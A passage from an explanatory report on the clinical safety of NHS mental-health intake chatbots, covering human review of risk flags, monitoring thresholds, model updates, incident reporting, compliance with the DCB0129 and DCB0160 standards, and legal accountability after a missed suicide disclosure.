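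Patients also need to know that staff may read their conversations. In a NICE survey with 433 responses, 82% of people were willing to use digital technology before an assessment, but some worried about data privacy. Several participants in the Sona study were surprised when a clinician contacted them, including some who remembered reading that this could happen. One suggested a separate page at sign-up instead of a line in the terms of service. The notice on an intake chatbot's first page should therefore say that staff may also read conversations without a flag, to check that the software is working.

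### What makes review a real control

A hazard log can list "clinician reviews all flags" as a control even if the review achieves little. How well the review works depends first on how much time the reviewer has. If the invented service sets aside 60 hours a year for 1,425 flags, the reviewer has two and a half minutes for each and will read only the highlighted words. The rota should show the full 240 hours, plus time for calls.

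Reviewers need the authority to phone a patient, bring an assessment forward and overrule the software without asking a manager. If they see the same failure several times, they need to be able to report it directly to the clinical safety officer, who can press for the service to suspend the chatbot. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that automation bias seems to vary with accountability as well as with the task and the interface, which is a reason to record a named person's decision on every flag.

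Reviewers need to see the full conversation on the same screen as the flag. If they have to log in to another system to open it, they will often skip reading it on a busy day.

The service can test this by adding invented disclosures to the reviewers' list, with their agreement but without telling them when. If reviewers clear two of 20, the service learns that they are missing some disclosures, which its records of completed reviews would not show. As in the out-of-hours drill, a supervisor must be able to step in before anyone calls the emergency services.

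Reviewers' findings have to reach the manufacturer quickly. The service should send it the wording of both misses and false alarms, without identifying details, and ask what it changed as a result. In the review of the Parkinson's chatbot, reviewers found that a user had disclosed suicidal thoughts shortly after being diagnosed and the chatbot had given no crisis contacts. The developer then revised the crisis instructions and tested the same conversation again, and the chatbot responded as intended. But the review had started only after the 129 days were over, and people used the chatbot anonymously, so nobody could contact the user.

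## Monitoring, software changes and incident reporting after launch

Monitoring under DCB0160 has to start on launch day, because an NHS service must notice a failure like the one in the Parkinson's chatbot in time to phone the patient.

### Keeping the hazard log up to date

The invented service reviews its hazard log monthly for the first three months and then quarterly. It also reviews the log after an incident, a new software version or a change in the service, such as shorter phone line hours.

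At each review, the clinical safety officer checks that every control still exists. The clinician named beside a control may have changed jobs, or the crisis team may have stopped accepting flags at weekends. Someone who only rereads the log will miss both problems. ai@cam (2026), the University of Cambridge's AI initiative, similarly argues that an institution can know a model is safe without knowing whether its own staff are using it safely.

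The team also replaces its estimates with counts. Before launch, it expected the software and the fixed question together to miss between 5 and 25 disclosures a year. After six months, it can compare that range with the number of missed disclosures clinicians have found at assessments.

### What to measure and when to act

The service has chosen six measures and written down in advance when someone must act on each. All the figures are invented.

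| Measure | Normal level | Someone must act if |
|---|---|---|
| Flags from the software | 27 a week | There are fewer than 17 or more than 38 in a week, or none for two days |
| Time from disclosure to first call | Within an hour for 95% of confirmed flags | Anyone waits more than two hours |
| Abandoned conversations | 20% of those started | The figure is above 25% for two weeks running |
| Complaints | One or two a month | Any complaint says the chatbot ignored or mishandled a disclosure |
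| Misses found later | One a month | There are four in a month, or one leads to serious harm |
| Nightly test disclosures | The software flags 190 of 200 | It flags fewer than 180 |

The limits for flags allow for random variation. With an average of 27 flags a week, the count will fall below 17 or above 38 about twice a year even if nothing is wrong. But if flags are equally likely at any time, the chance of none on two particular days is about one in 2,500, so two days without a flag probably mean a broken connection.

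The service should look at the longest waits for a first call as well as the median. If clinicians phone 90 people within 20 minutes and ten others wait all weekend, the median is still under 20 minutes.

Monitoring limits need a clinical basis as well as a statistical one. MHRA's *Advancing AI Regulation in Healthcare* (2026), in a review of the agency's testing programme for AI devices, notes that a statistically significant result is not always clinically important and recommends basing thresholds on outcomes that matter clinically. For example, a small but statistically significant rise in false alarms may need only an extra hour on the staff rota. The service must immediately investigate a missed disclosure that ends in a suicide attempt, even though a single case does not establish the miss rate.

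According to the same review, reviewers may also become less careful as they come to trust the software, so the service should repeat its test with invented disclosures every few months.

#### Why the flag rate can look normal

The number of flags is easy to count but is a poor guide to how many acute disclosures the software misses. Suppose an update reduces the share it flags from 95% to 85%. The software would then miss 75 a year instead of 25, but the total number of flags would fall by only about one a week. Normal variation would hide a drop that small for about two years. Counting only the flags that clinicians confirm would still take eight or nine months to reveal it.

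If the same update also increased false alarms from 10% to 12% of the other conversations, the total would rise from 1,425 to 1,565 flags a year. A manager might think the software had become more cautious, when it was missing three times as many people.

Nightly tests work much faster. If the software normally flags 190 of 200 test disclosures, a fall to 170 shows up the next morning. The tests must run on the same version and settings that patients use, and the software must label the test messages so that they don't reach the duty clinician's list. The tests cover only wording that somebody thought of, so the team should keep adding disclosures that the software has missed in real use, with identifying details removed. The team should also withhold some test messages from the manufacturer, which might otherwise adjust the software until it passes the test without improving it for patients.

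### Switching the chatbot off

Someone must have the authority to suspend the chatbot at any hour. At the invented service, the duty clinician or the on-call manager can do so without asking anyone. Only the executive who authorised the launch can turn it back on, with written advice from the clinical safety officer. Stopping the chatbot should be easier than restarting it, because the person on duty at 2 a.m. will know that something is wrong but probably won't know the cause.

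The other referral route needs enough capacity for the extra work. The chatbot brings in about 192 referrals a week. If each took 20 minutes by phone, handling them all would take 64 hours a week, or nearly two full-time posts. Most services could not find those staff at short notice, so the invented service also keeps a fixed online form ready, with the same question about suicide.

Switching to the form could make things worse if the service did nothing else. The fixed question identifies 80% of people at acute risk, so by itself it would miss disclosures at a rate of 100 a year. The chatbot and the question together miss at most 25 a year when the software is working normally, and the faulty version of the chatbot, which catches 85%, misses 75 even without the question. A clinician therefore has to read every referral while the form is in use, which takes about 32 hours a week at ten minutes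 each.

The best response depends on the fault. If the chatbot is giving harmful replies, the service should suspend it immediately. If it has started missing some disclosures, the service might keep it open while clinicians read every conversation, since closing it would also turn away people who only ask for help at night. If the connection that carries flags has failed, the form needs a different one.

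When a service suspends the chatbot or withdraws it permanently, staff must still resolve any open flags and follow up unfinished referrals for patients who have already used it. They must also put a notice on the web page with the phone number and crisis contacts. The service must keep the conversations and software logs for as long as its records policy requires, because somebody may need them to investigate a death months later.

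### When the manufacturer changes the model or its instructions

If the manufacturer wants to replace the language model in the invented service's chatbot with a newer one, both organisations have clinical safety work to do before patients use the new version, because DCB0129 and DCB0160 apply to changes as well as to first releases.

1. The manufacturer records what will change and why, and its clinical safety officer lists the hazards the change could affect.
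2. Its testers run every test disclosure through the old and new versions several times and compare the results message by message.
3. The manufacturer decides whether the change affects the product's intended purpose, device class or certificate.
4. It updates its hazard log, reissues its clinical safety case report and obtains top management's approval for the release.
5. It sends each customer the new report, the test results, a release date and any change to the controls the customer must run.
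6. The trust's clinical safety officer checks whether local assumptions still hold, and staff repeat the scripted disclosures through their own record system.
7. The trust updates its own hazard log and safety case report, and its executive lead approves the new version or asks for a delay.
8. The manufacturer releases the new version and keeps the old one ready in case it has to go back.

Comparing individual messages matters because two versions can have the same score but different faults. If each misses 10 of 200 test disclosures, both score 95%. But a clinician would be far more worried by a new version that missed six vague hints and four plain statements of intent than by an old version that missed ten vague hints.

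Manufacturers often release a new version to a few users first, which helps find crashes but is a poor way to find missed disclosures. If one patient in ten at the invented service gets the new version, only about one of them a week will disclose an acute risk. Manufacturers can learn more by running the new detection model silently alongside the old one on every conversation, if the trust's data protection terms allow it, and having clinicians read the cases where the two disagree. This method cannot test the chatbot's replies, because patients respond only to the version they see.

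Not every change needs all this work.

| Change | What to retest | Safety case reports | Device approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct a phone number in a fixed message | The number and its link | Both organisations record the new version | Unlikely to need any |
| Rewrite the model's instructions | All test disclosures and the chatbot's replies | The manufacturer reissues its report; the trust revises its own if behaviour or local controls change | Depends on what the new instructions make the chatbot do |
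| Replace the language model | The whole product, including flags in the record system | Both reissue their reports before release | Outside body probably involved for Class IIa; manufacturer's own assessment for Class I |
| Add suggested diagnoses | The whole product, plus how clinicians use the suggestions | Both add new hazards and reissue their reports | Could move a Class I product into Class IIa |

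The tests by Goel and colleagues showed that instructions alone can change how safely a model responds to suicidal messages. Rewritten instructions therefore need a version number and a test record, as code does.

The manufacturer of a Class IIa chatbot must tell its approved or notified body about a substantial change, and that body considers whether the certificate still covers the product. A Class I manufacturer assesses the change alone, including whether it moves the product into Class IIa. The trust should ask for the manufacturer's decision in writing, with reasons, because an existing certificate may not cover the changed version.

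These checks can also delay improvements. A company that finds its chatbot misreading a common phrase may be able to correct the instructions in an afternoon, but patients are at risk until the change is approved. According to HTN, the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare found that the current framework does not easily allow the regular upkeep AI models need.

A "predetermined change control plan" could let a manufacturer make certain changes without seeking approval each time. The manufacturer describes in advance what those changes are, how it will make them safely and what effect they should have. According to an NHS account, these plans originated with the US Food and Drug Administration, and the UK intends to introduce them. For an intake chatbot, a plan might allow new instructions that catch more test disclosures without missing any that the old version caught,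 but it should not cover a new diagnostic function.

### When another company's model changes without notice

The manufacturer can follow all these steps only if it knows about the change. Many chatbots send each message to a language model run by another company, which may update the model, add a safety filter or retire a version. The MHRA's review of its testing programme found that the behaviour of products based on language models can shift significantly without any explicit change to their design.

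Changes to a chatbot's model or filters can cause mundane faults. Suppose the chatbot's software sends a flag only when the model answers "RISK: YES" to a disclosure. If the model answers "Risk: likely" after an update, the software sends nothing, even though the model recognised the disclosure. A new filter might also block any message about suicide, so that the patient who most needs a reply sees an error page.

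Working out whom the fault affected also becomes harder. If a complaint reveals the fault and nobody knows when the model changed, the service has to reread every conversation since its last successful test. If that test was three weeks ago, staff have about 577 conversations to read, which takes 96 hours. With nightly tests, they have about 27, which takes under five hours.

The manufacturer's contract with the model company should fix the model version and require the company to give notice before changing or retiring it. The software should also flag a conversation if it receives an error, a blocked message or an answer it cannot interpret. This will cause more false alarms during an outage, but staff will know that the detection system has stopped working. If the model company refuses to fix a version, the manufacturer needs to record that as a hazard and tell its customers.

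### Reporting one missed disclosure

On a Tuesday night, a man writes to the invented service's chatbot, "I've worked out how I'd do it, and my sister can have the car." The software doesn't flag the message, and he answers "no" to the fixed question. Nine days later, he survives a suicide attempt, and the hospital's mental health team phones the service.

The service first makes sure that the patient is receiving care and that someone will tell him about the missed disclosure. It then saves the full conversation, the software version, the instructions and the logs. If the manufacturer updates the chatbot before then, the failure may be impossible to reproduce.

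| Route | Who reports | When |
|---|---|---|
| The service's own incident system | The member of staff who took the call | Same day, under the service's own rule |
| Learn from Patient Safety Events, NHS England's national database | The trust, usually through its incident system | As soon as staff have recorded the incident |
| The manufacturer | The clinical safety officer | Same day, under the service's own rule |
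| The MHRA's Yellow Card scheme | Staff, the patient or a relative | No fixed legal deadline, but promptly |
| The manufacturer's report to the MHRA | The manufacturer or its UK representative | Within 2, 10 or 15 days |

A local incident report starts the trust's own investigation. NHS England can use the national database to find patterns across services, provided that staff name the chatbot and its version instead of writing "IT problem". A Yellow Card report about the product goes directly to the regulator. The safety officer shouldn't assume that an entry in one system will reach the others.

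The manufacturer's reporting deadlines come from post-market surveillance rules, which govern how companies monitor devices already on sale and have applied in Great Britain since 16 June 2025. Digital Health's *MHRA issues guidance on medical device surveillance regulation* (2025) lists limits of two days for public health threats, 10 days for deaths and unexpected serious harm, and 15 days for other serious incidents. According to MHRA's *Vigilance reporting requirements*, companies must also report trends and "field safety corrective actions", the steps they take to address a safety problem in devices already in use.

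The time limit for reporting to the MHRA starts when the manufacturer learns of the incident. If the trust investigates for four weeks before telling the manufacturer, the MHRA might not receive the manufacturer's report for 38 days, even if the manufacturer meets the 10-day limit.

The manufacturer would have a weak argument if it claimed that the software did not injure the man, because most harm from medical software is indirect. AI Standards Hub's *Guidance for manufacturers on reporting adverse incidents*, which summarises an earlier version of the MHRA's guidance, lists delayed treatment and absence of treatment as examples. A mistake by the user does not necessarily rule out a report either. NHS's *Identifying adverse incidents for software as a medical device* includes the case of a woman who enters a wrong value into a contraception app, relies on the result and becomes pregnant.

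The company could more plausibly argue that the harm was expected, because its hazard log already lists missed disclosures, and that it therefore has 15 days to report instead of 10. But listing a type of failure does not show that the company expected this one, so it is safer to report within 10 days and add details later.

The company would have to assess the missed disclosure even if the man had come to no harm, because the rules also cover incidents that might have led to death or serious deterioration.

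A fault at one service may affect every other customer. If the manufacturer had 50 customers the size of the invented service and its software stopped sending flags at all of them, about 65 correct flags a day would be lost across the country. The company would have to warn all 50 services immediately and consider whether the two-day limit applied.

If a chatbot falls outside medical device law, its manufacturer has no duty to report incidents under that law. The trust can still report them through its own system and the national database, and DCB0129 still requires the manufacturer to manage safety incidents.

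### Why harm from mental health software is under-reported

Regulators hear about few of these incidents. The MHRA's *Report on Adverse Event (AE) reporting in digital mental health technologies* (2025) cites a review in which only six of 23 trials (26%) reported adverse events with their main results. Even those six used different methods to judge whether an event was serious, expected or related to the product. The sample is small, but trials have researchers whose job includes following up participants. Ordinary NHS services usually do not, so they probably detect fewer adverse events.

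The MHRA attributes part of the problem to remote delivery, since no clinician is present when someone uses the software. It gives the example of a chatbot encouraging suicidal thoughts, a dangerous failure that would be obvious to anyone who read the transcript. Missed disclosures are especially hard to recognise because the patient's referral looks ordinary. If the patient later harms themselves, staff may attribute this to depression and never open the transcript.

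Staff who recognise the failure may not know where to report it. Responses to the National Commission's call for evidence described under-reporting, inconsistent reporting and a lack of awareness of the Yellow Card scheme, according to HTN's *National Commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* (2026). The MHRA has edited the Yellow Card website to make clear that the scheme accepts reports about mental health software. It has also published online training with NHS England to teach the public and professionals how to report concerns.

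Some failures go undiscovered or unreported at each stage, so the MHRA may learn of only a few. Suppose the invented service misses 25 disclosures in a year and later discovers 12 of them. If staff record half of those as incidents and send Yellow Cards for half of the incidents, the MHRA receives three reports. A service that never compares the chatbot's flags with clinicians' assessments might send none. Buyers should therefore be wary of a company that cites an absence of reports as evidence of safety, and should not penalise a service for reporting more than its neighbours.

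### When national investigators become involved

The trust investigates its own incidents, but it cannot easily see whether the same failure has happened elsewhere. The Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB) investigates patient safety problems across England to identify lessons for the health system, without assigning blame. It could investigate if reports from several services pointed to a shared cause, such as a model update or a common misunderstanding about who reads flags at night. Unlike a single trust, HSSIB could examine both the manufacturer's design and the services' staffing.

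In *Our response to the National Commission's recommendations* (2026), HSSIB's interim chief executive, Rosie Benneyworth, says it has launched an investigation into AI-based ambient voice technology in hospitals, where adoption is accelerating before people fully understand the safety implications. The findings may help services that use intake chatbots, since both products write summaries that busy clinicians may stop checking. But HSSIB chooses its investigations, so a trust cannot rely on it to examine a particular incident.

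### What the National Commission recommended

The National Commission wants regulators to pay more attention to how AI devices perform after launch. MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) summarises its main proposals.

With staged authorisation, new AI models would start under close supervision and tight limits, and gain fuller authorisation once they had proved safe in real use. According to HTN, the first users could be healthcare providers that had demonstrated their readiness for AI.

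This could produce evidence that no single service can collect. Suppose five services the size of the hypothetical service read every chatbot conversation for three months, 12,500 in total, including about 625 acute disclosures. If the software missed 31 of those disclosures and the readers recognised all 625, the services could estimate its true miss rate at roughly 3% to 7%. The reading would take about 2,080 hours and would need funding. Patients would also need to know that they were using a product still under supervision.

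The Commission recommended continuous monitoring of devices throughout their working life instead of relying on a single approval. It also recommended more regular performance reports, and ways for manufacturers to report worsening performance and emerging risks. Such a report could show that detection had fallen from 95% to 85% before anyone had linked the fall to an injured patient. In the Commission's research, 65% of respondents thought more needed to be done on post-market surveillance.

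The NHS would have to do much of the monitoring. Jennifer Dixon, chief executive of the Health Foundation, which carried out research for the Commission, said the real test would be whether the NHS had the capacity, skills and systems to monitor AI at the scale needed. At the invented service, staff already spend about 240 hours a year reading flags, not including any time spent looking for cases the flags missed.

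Public safety information would let anyone look up the safety record of a particular AI device, including adverse incidents. A patient or a trust could then see problems that other services had reported. But a count of incidents alone could mislead, because ten reports about a chatbot with 500,000 users could mean that it is safe or that hardly anyone reports problems. The count should appear with the number of users, the software version and how services looked for failures.

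The Commission also called for stronger enforcement powers, including fines for manufacturers that break the rules. MHRA's *Government backs recommendations of NHS doctors-led AI Commission* (2026) summarises the October response, in which the government promised draft guidance on managing changes to AI devices by December 2026, a consultation in 2027 on which products count as devices and in which class, and a full timetable by spring 2027. On staged authorisation, the government has agreed only to explore new pathways.

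The next phase of the MHRA's AI Airlock programme will test ways of monitoring AI devices in use, and the MHRA planned to choose the first companies in November 2026. Until new rules follow, a manufacturer can change a Class I chatbot on its own judgement. An NHS service that wants to know whether the new version misses more disclosures has to ask for the test results or run its own tests.

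## How far NHS organisations follow the standards, and what enforces them

No national body keeps figures on how many NHS organisations follow DCB0129 and DCB0160. The best evidence comes from freedom of information requests that researchers sent to the organisations.

### What NHS organisations reported in 2025

For *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards*, Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues (2025) asked all 239 NHS trusts and integrated care boards in England how many digital tools they used. (Integrated care boards plan and pay for NHS services in their areas.) The requests, sent in February and March 2025, also asked how many of the tools had a clinical safety case report from the manufacturer, the organisation or both. By June, 204 organisations had replied, and the 178 that gave a total number of tools reported 14,747 deployments between them. A product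 used by 50 trusts counts as 50 deployments, because each trust needs its own assessment under DCB0160.

| Safety case reports on file | Share of tools | Tools in the calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 17.3% | 9,292 |
| Manufacturer's only | 8.7% | 8,560 |
| Deploying organisation's only | 4.6% | 9,014 |
| Neither | 70.1% | 8,536 |

The shares add up to slightly more than 100% because some organisations answered only some of the questions.

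The median organisation had both reports for 25.6% of its tools. Across all tools, the figure was only 17.3%, because organisations with many tools tended to do worse and accounted for most of the tools. Thirteen organisations had both reports for every tool, including a trust with 50 tools, so full compliance is possible. Another 16 had no safety case for any tool.

### How reliable the figures are

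The study's estimate that more than 10,000 tools have no safety case is an extrapolation. The organisations gave full answers for 8,536 tools and reported that 5,982 of them had no safety case. The estimate assumes that the other 6,211 tools are similar. If all of those had at least one report, 41% of all the tools would have neither, and if none of them did, 83% would. Even 41% would be a poor result for standards that the NHS adopted in 2009.

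Poor records could distort the result in either direction. One organisation counted only its "five core EPR systems" (electronic patient records), and three trusts reported just three tools each. Tools left off an organisation's list probably have no safety case, so the true position may be worse. But one organisation said it expects suppliers to provide DCB0129 documents by default and does not record them, so some manufacturers may have written safety cases that their customers never asked to see.

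The researchers counted safety case reports without judging their quality. They would therefore have counted a trust as compliant if it had merely filled in a template, and as non-compliant if it had assessed a tool carefully but lost the report.

The study did not measure harm either, but it lists software faults that went unnoticed for years. One was an error in a company's version of QRISK2, a calculator of heart disease risk. The error affected at least 260,000 people over seven years, though this example does not show that a safety case would have caught it.

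Two of the researchers, Youssof Oskrochi and Keith Grimes, work for Curistica, according to Digital Health News' *More than 70% of NHS DHTs have no clinical safety assurance*, and have commercial interests in this field. Those interests matter more when judging their recommendations than when judging the counts, which NHS organisations supplied. Ben Jeeves, who chairs a national council of clinical safety officers, called the findings "alarming but not surprising".

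### Why so many tools lack a safety case

The same researchers later analysed the organisations' comments and their safety officers' hours. BMJ Group's August 2026 press release, *Due to lack of safety architecture to support envisaged digital transformation*, summarises the results. NHS trusts had an average of 1.3 full-time clinical safety officers, and integrated care boards had 0.4. These figures probably overstate the time available, since officers typically had other duties. At 11 organisations, a senior leader such as the chief nurse held the role.

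The average trust in the original study had 107 tools. With 1.3 full-time officers, it could spend less than three working days a year on each, which is too little to assess a complex product properly.

Many organisations also misunderstood the standards. Some refused to answer the researchers, citing exemptions meant for crime prevention or health and safety. One said it reviewed older systems only after a serious incident or when someone developed them further. *The NHS's digital blind spot* (Grimes and Oskrochi, 2025) reports that a letter from NHS England about AI scribes revealed that many clinicians did not know their legal obligations when using digital tools.

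### What the study implies for an intake chatbot

The 70% figure for tools without a safety case covers every kind of digital tool, and the study does not give separate figures for chatbots. Many of the tools without safety cases are old. One organisation began its clinical safety work in 2022 and applied it only to new systems and upgrades. Intake chatbots are newer, and NICE has made DTAC approval, which includes DCB0129, a condition of using Limbic Access and Wysa Digital Referral Assistant. These two products are therefore more likely than the average tool to have the manufacturer's half of the evidence.

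Compliance with the local half of the standards is more doubtful, because each service has to write its own assessment and may never have to show it to anyone outside. Only about 22% of the tools in the study had one. The study covered only trusts and integrated care boards, so it leaves out private providers of Talking Therapies, such as Vita Health Group.

Anyone can send a trust a freedom of information request for the date of a chatbot's DCB0160 safety case report, the software version the report covers and the date of the last review. If a private company runs the service, the request may have to go to the integrated care board that pays for it. A researcher could send the same request about every Talking Therapies service to produce the national figure for chatbots that the 2025 study cannot provide.

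### Whether the standards are law

NHS England confirmed in its 2026 consultation that health and care bodies still only have to "have regard to" the standards, although Oskrochi and colleagues call compliance a legal requirement.

The duty comes from section 250 of the Health and Social Care Act 2012, which lets the health secretary and NHS England publish "information standards", including DCB0129 and DCB0160. Under the original wording, an organisation had to consider a standard but could depart from it with a justification, according to NHS England's *Legislative changes and mandatory Information Standards*. The law firm Mills & Reeve says in *The future of data sharing in health and social care* (2025) that there were "no consequences for noncompliance". In April 2025 a minister told Parliament that low compliance with information standards was making it hard to improve care (Hansard,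 2025).

The original section did not cover companies that only supply software, so the Act put no duty on manufacturers to follow DCB0129, which sets out what they should do. Compliance has depended largely on customers refusing to buy products without a safety case, and the study suggests that many customers never ask for one.

Parliament has since strengthened section 250 twice:

- The *Health and Care Act 2022* changed the duty from "have regard to" to "must comply". This took effect on 7 July 2025 and covers both public bodies and private providers that have to register with the Care Quality Commission (CQC).
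- The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 allowed standards to bind IT providers as well, from 5 February 2026. The amended part of the 2012 Act, *Health and adult social care services*, defines these as anyone who markets or supplies information technology for health or adult social care in England, even free of charge. A company that offers a trust a free trial of its chatbot would therefore qualify.

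Neither change has yet altered the duty under the 2018 versions of DCB0129 and DCB0160. The stronger duty applies to standards published under the amended section, and those standards must specify who has to follow them. According to *NHS* (Kemp, 2025), a note for members of a diagnostics trade association, older standards keep the weaker duty until they are revoked or republished. NHS England says future revisions of the two standards are likely to use the new powers.

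The difference matters most to a trust that has thought about the standard and decided not to follow all of it.

| What the trust did before opening its chatbot | Under the present duty | Once the stronger duty applies |
|---|---|---|
| Followed DCB0160 in full | Lawful | Lawful |
| Considered DCB0160 and recorded good reasons for departing from part of it | Probably lawful | A breach, unless the trust has a waiver |
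| Never considered DCB0160 | A breach | A breach |

A trust with neither a safety case nor a written reason for lacking one would find it hard to show that it had regard to the standard. For many of the tools in the 2025 study, organisations may therefore not have met even the weaker duty, although the study did not collect their reasons.

NHS England also says that NHS bodies must comply with mandatory information standards as a condition of their provider licence. It does not explain whether this condition requires full compliance with the 2018 texts. For a particular chatbot, contracts can require compliance regardless of what the Act requires. A commissioner can require the service to follow DCB0160, and the service can require the manufacturer to follow DCB0129.

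### Who could act on a breach

Several bodies could act if an NHS service opened a chatbot without a safety case.

| Body | What it could do | What limits it at present |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated care board | Require a local safety case in its contract with the service, and ask to see it | Nine boards had no safety case for any of their own tools |
| CQC | Treat the missing assessment as evidence of unsafe care or poor governance | It does not assess or approve particular technologies |
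| NHS England | Use its enforcement powers over trusts and integrated care boards | Nobody routinely monitors compliance with the two standards |
| Health secretary | Demand documents, ask an IT company to comply and criticise it publicly | The revised standards that would bind IT companies do not exist yet |

CQC's *Artificial intelligence in health and social care* (2026) explains that the regulator judges AI under general rules, such as those on safe care and good governance. Its most specific guidance, *GP mythbuster 109*, tells GP practices that inspectors will look for a hazard log, a trained clinical safety officer and evidence that people check what the AI produces. Inspectors could reasonably ask a Talking Therapies service for the same things, but the guidance does not commit them to it. Even in a GP practice, they may not look at every topic in each assessment.

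NHS England can take enforcement action against integrated care boards and providers of NHS services, but its *NHS enforcement guidance* notes that providers offering only GP or primary dental services are outside this regime. According to the 2025 study, nobody routinely enforces the two standards. It recommends that the CQC do so, and that compliance count in the framework NHS England uses to judge trusts.

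The health secretary's new powers over IT companies are fairly mild. Under the amended *Health and Social Care Act 2012*, the minister can send a company a notice asking it to comply within a set period of at least 28 days. The minister can also publish a statement that the company appears to be breaking a standard, after giving it a chance to respond. The company could lose NHS sales because of the bad publicity, but the minister cannot use either power to take a chatbot out of use.

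These powers are also unsuitable for an urgent fault. If a manufacturer's chatbot stopped sending flags at 50 services the size of the invented one, patients would lose about 1,800 correct flags in 28 days. The services would have to suspend the chatbot themselves, and the MHRA could act separately if the product was a medical device.

The government can also create an accreditation scheme for health IT, which could save each trust from checking every manufacturer's file alone. In July 2026, the law firm HCR Law wrote in *HealthTech regulation* that the regulations needed to set up the scheme were "nowhere in sight".

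Private providers may eventually face tougher penalties than NHS trusts. Mills & Reeve explains that the 2022 Act allows regulations to impose fines on health and care providers that are not public bodies. Once the revised standards apply, a company running a Talking Therapies service could be fined if its chatbot had no safety case, while a trust in the same position would answer to NHS England under its licence.

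### The review of the two standards

NHS England announced its review in December 2024. It planned to review DCB0129 first and DCB0160 later in 2025, according to Digital Health News' *NHS England launches digital clinical safety standards review* (2024). It consulted on both together instead, and the consultation closed in September 2026.

The focus groups in 2025 thought the current ways of securing compliance were insufficient, and called for better tracking, clearer consequences and closer links with inspection. The consultation focused more on possible support, including templates, training, mentoring and product certification, and asked for ideas on stronger oversight only in an open question.

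AI may also get less attention than the focus groups wanted. NHS England told respondents that changes to the standards themselves would probably come from the second part of the questionnaire. The question about AI is in the third part, and is only about whether the *implementation guidance* should cover AI-enabled technology. Guidance could explain how to test a new language model, but a manufacturer under pressure to release one might treat the advice as optional. For an intake chatbot, it would be better to require manufacturers to report how many disclosures each version missed, and in how many tests.

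#### Fewer requirements for low-risk tools

The focus groups widely supported risk tiers, under which safer products would have to meet fewer requirements. NHS England has asked for views on the idea but has not proposed a particular scheme.

Tiers could help trusts with their backlog. A trust with 49 tools, the median in the study, and both safety cases for a quarter of them would have 37 left to deal with. If each took an officer ten days, the work would take 370 officer-days, or about 15 months for 1.3 full-time officers with nothing else to do. If only ten of the tools needed the full process and the other 27 needed a day each, it would take 127 officer-days, or just over five months.

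The benefit depends on putting tools in the right tier. Medical device class would be a poor guide, because Wysa's assistant is in Class I even though a missed disclosure could end in a death. Karen Whitton of the consultancy 8fold Governance suggests a better starting point in *Version 2 of DCB0129 and DCB0160* (2025), which recommends drawing on IEC 62304, an international standard that classifies medical software by the harm a failure could cause. On that basis, an intake chatbot that asks about suicide belongs in the top tier, and an appointment reminder probably does not.

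The consultation also asks whether the two standards should apply to medical devices. Removing devices from DCB0129 would spare manufacturers some duplication, but removing them from DCB0160 would be a serious mistake, because a service could then deploy Limbic Access with no local assessment under that standard.

#### The argument over heavier requirements

Oskrochi and colleagues argue that self-regulation has failed. They want outside checks on compliance, a central and preferably public database of manufacturers' safety case reports, and a way for trusts to share local assessments and warn each other about incidents. They also want the quality of safety cases checked, because officers can qualify after only 9 to 12 hours of training, much of it online.

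Whitton warns against placing more of the burden on manufacturers. Global companies may not have the staff for a separate British process, and some might give the UK lower priority, which would delay safe products as well as unsafe ones. She would let a manufacturer use its ISO 14971 file as the core of its DCB0129 submission, with a short annex for British requirements. Her firm, too, has a commercial interest in the outcome.

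The two positions overlap. Whitton objects particularly to trusts asking for different documents, and a central database would address this by letting a manufacturer with 50 customers submit its report once. The two sides would probably disagree about making the database public, because Whitton wants companies' intellectual property protected. Trusts could still benefit from a database that only clinical safety officers could open.

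A good first step would be to find out which services use a chatbot without a current local safety case, beginning with those that ask patients about suicide. Integrated care boards could start by asking the services they pay for, which would need no change to the standards. Extra paperwork would do little for patients while most tools lack the documents that the present standards require.

As of early December 2026, NHS England does not appear to have published the outcome of the review. Republishing the standards under the amended Act, with or without changes, would let it apply the stronger duty. If it republished them unchanged with no transition period, most trusts in the 2025 study would immediately be in breach for most of their tools. The Act addresses this problem by allowing regulations that would let NHS England waive a requirement for a limited period. A waiver might be reasonable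 for an old system that a trust is about to replace, but it would be much harder to justify for a new chatbot that asks people about suicidal thoughts.

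## Who is accountable when a chatbot misses a risk

A man with a partner and a young daughter refers himself to the invented service through its chatbot one Sunday evening. He types, "I've picked the day and I've got what I need." The software doesn't flag the message, and he answers "no" to the fixed question about suicide. His referral joins the ordinary queue for an appointment in three weeks. Two days before the appointment he dies by suicide, and nobody at the service has read what he wrote.

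When his family asks who is accountable, they could mean any of four things.

| Form of accountability | Who answers | To whom | What can follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compensation | Usually the trust, and sometimes the manufacturer | The family, by settlement or in a civil court | Money |
| Regulation | The trust and the manufacturer | The CQC, NHS England and the MHRA | Enforcement action, limits on the service or product, or prosecution |
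| Professional discipline | Registered clinicians, including clinical safety officers | Bodies such as the General Medical Council | Conditions on practice, suspension or removal from the register |
| Explanation | The trust, and anyone the coroner calls | The family and the coroner | An account of what happened, and sometimes a public report on preventing more deaths |

The family could lose a claim for compensation because nobody can prove that a phone call would have saved him, while a coroner could easily find that no clinician read his message.

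Assume first that everyone did what they had planned. The manufacturer tested its software with reasonable care. The service wrote its own safety case and knew that the software misses about 25 of the 500 acute disclosures it receives each year. Staff read only the flagged conversations.

### Suing for negligence

The family must prove that the trust owed the man a duty of care, that it failed to meet the required standard, and that this failure caused his death. NHS Resolution notes that no court has yet clarified the standard for care that involves AI.

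The closest thing to an answer is a legal statement from July 2026 by the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a panel of judges, lawyers and academics. *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, drafted by Lavy, Munden and colleagues, sets out how existing law would apply when AI causes unintended harm. The statement does not bind the courts, and it leaves out issues arising from public authorities' use of AI, according to Stevens & Bolton's *UKJT Legal Statement on liability for AI harms* (2026). It therefore offers little help to a family that also wants to sue a trust under the Human Rights Act.

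#### Was he a patient yet?

The Supreme Court's decision in *Darnley v Croydon Health Services NHS Trust* (2018) makes it difficult for the trust to argue that it owed him no duty until it had accepted his referral. In that case, an A&E receptionist told a man with a head injury that he would wait four or five hours, when a nurse would have seen him within 30 minutes. He went home and suffered permanent brain damage. The court decided that the man became the hospital's patient when staff booked him in, and that the hospital's duty covered misleading information from a receptionist.

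A judge could easily treat submitting a referral as equivalent to booking in, especially when the service has asked the person about suicide. The outcome is less certain if the person abandons the referral halfway. *Darnley* also gives a trust good reason to check what its chatbot tells people about waiting times.

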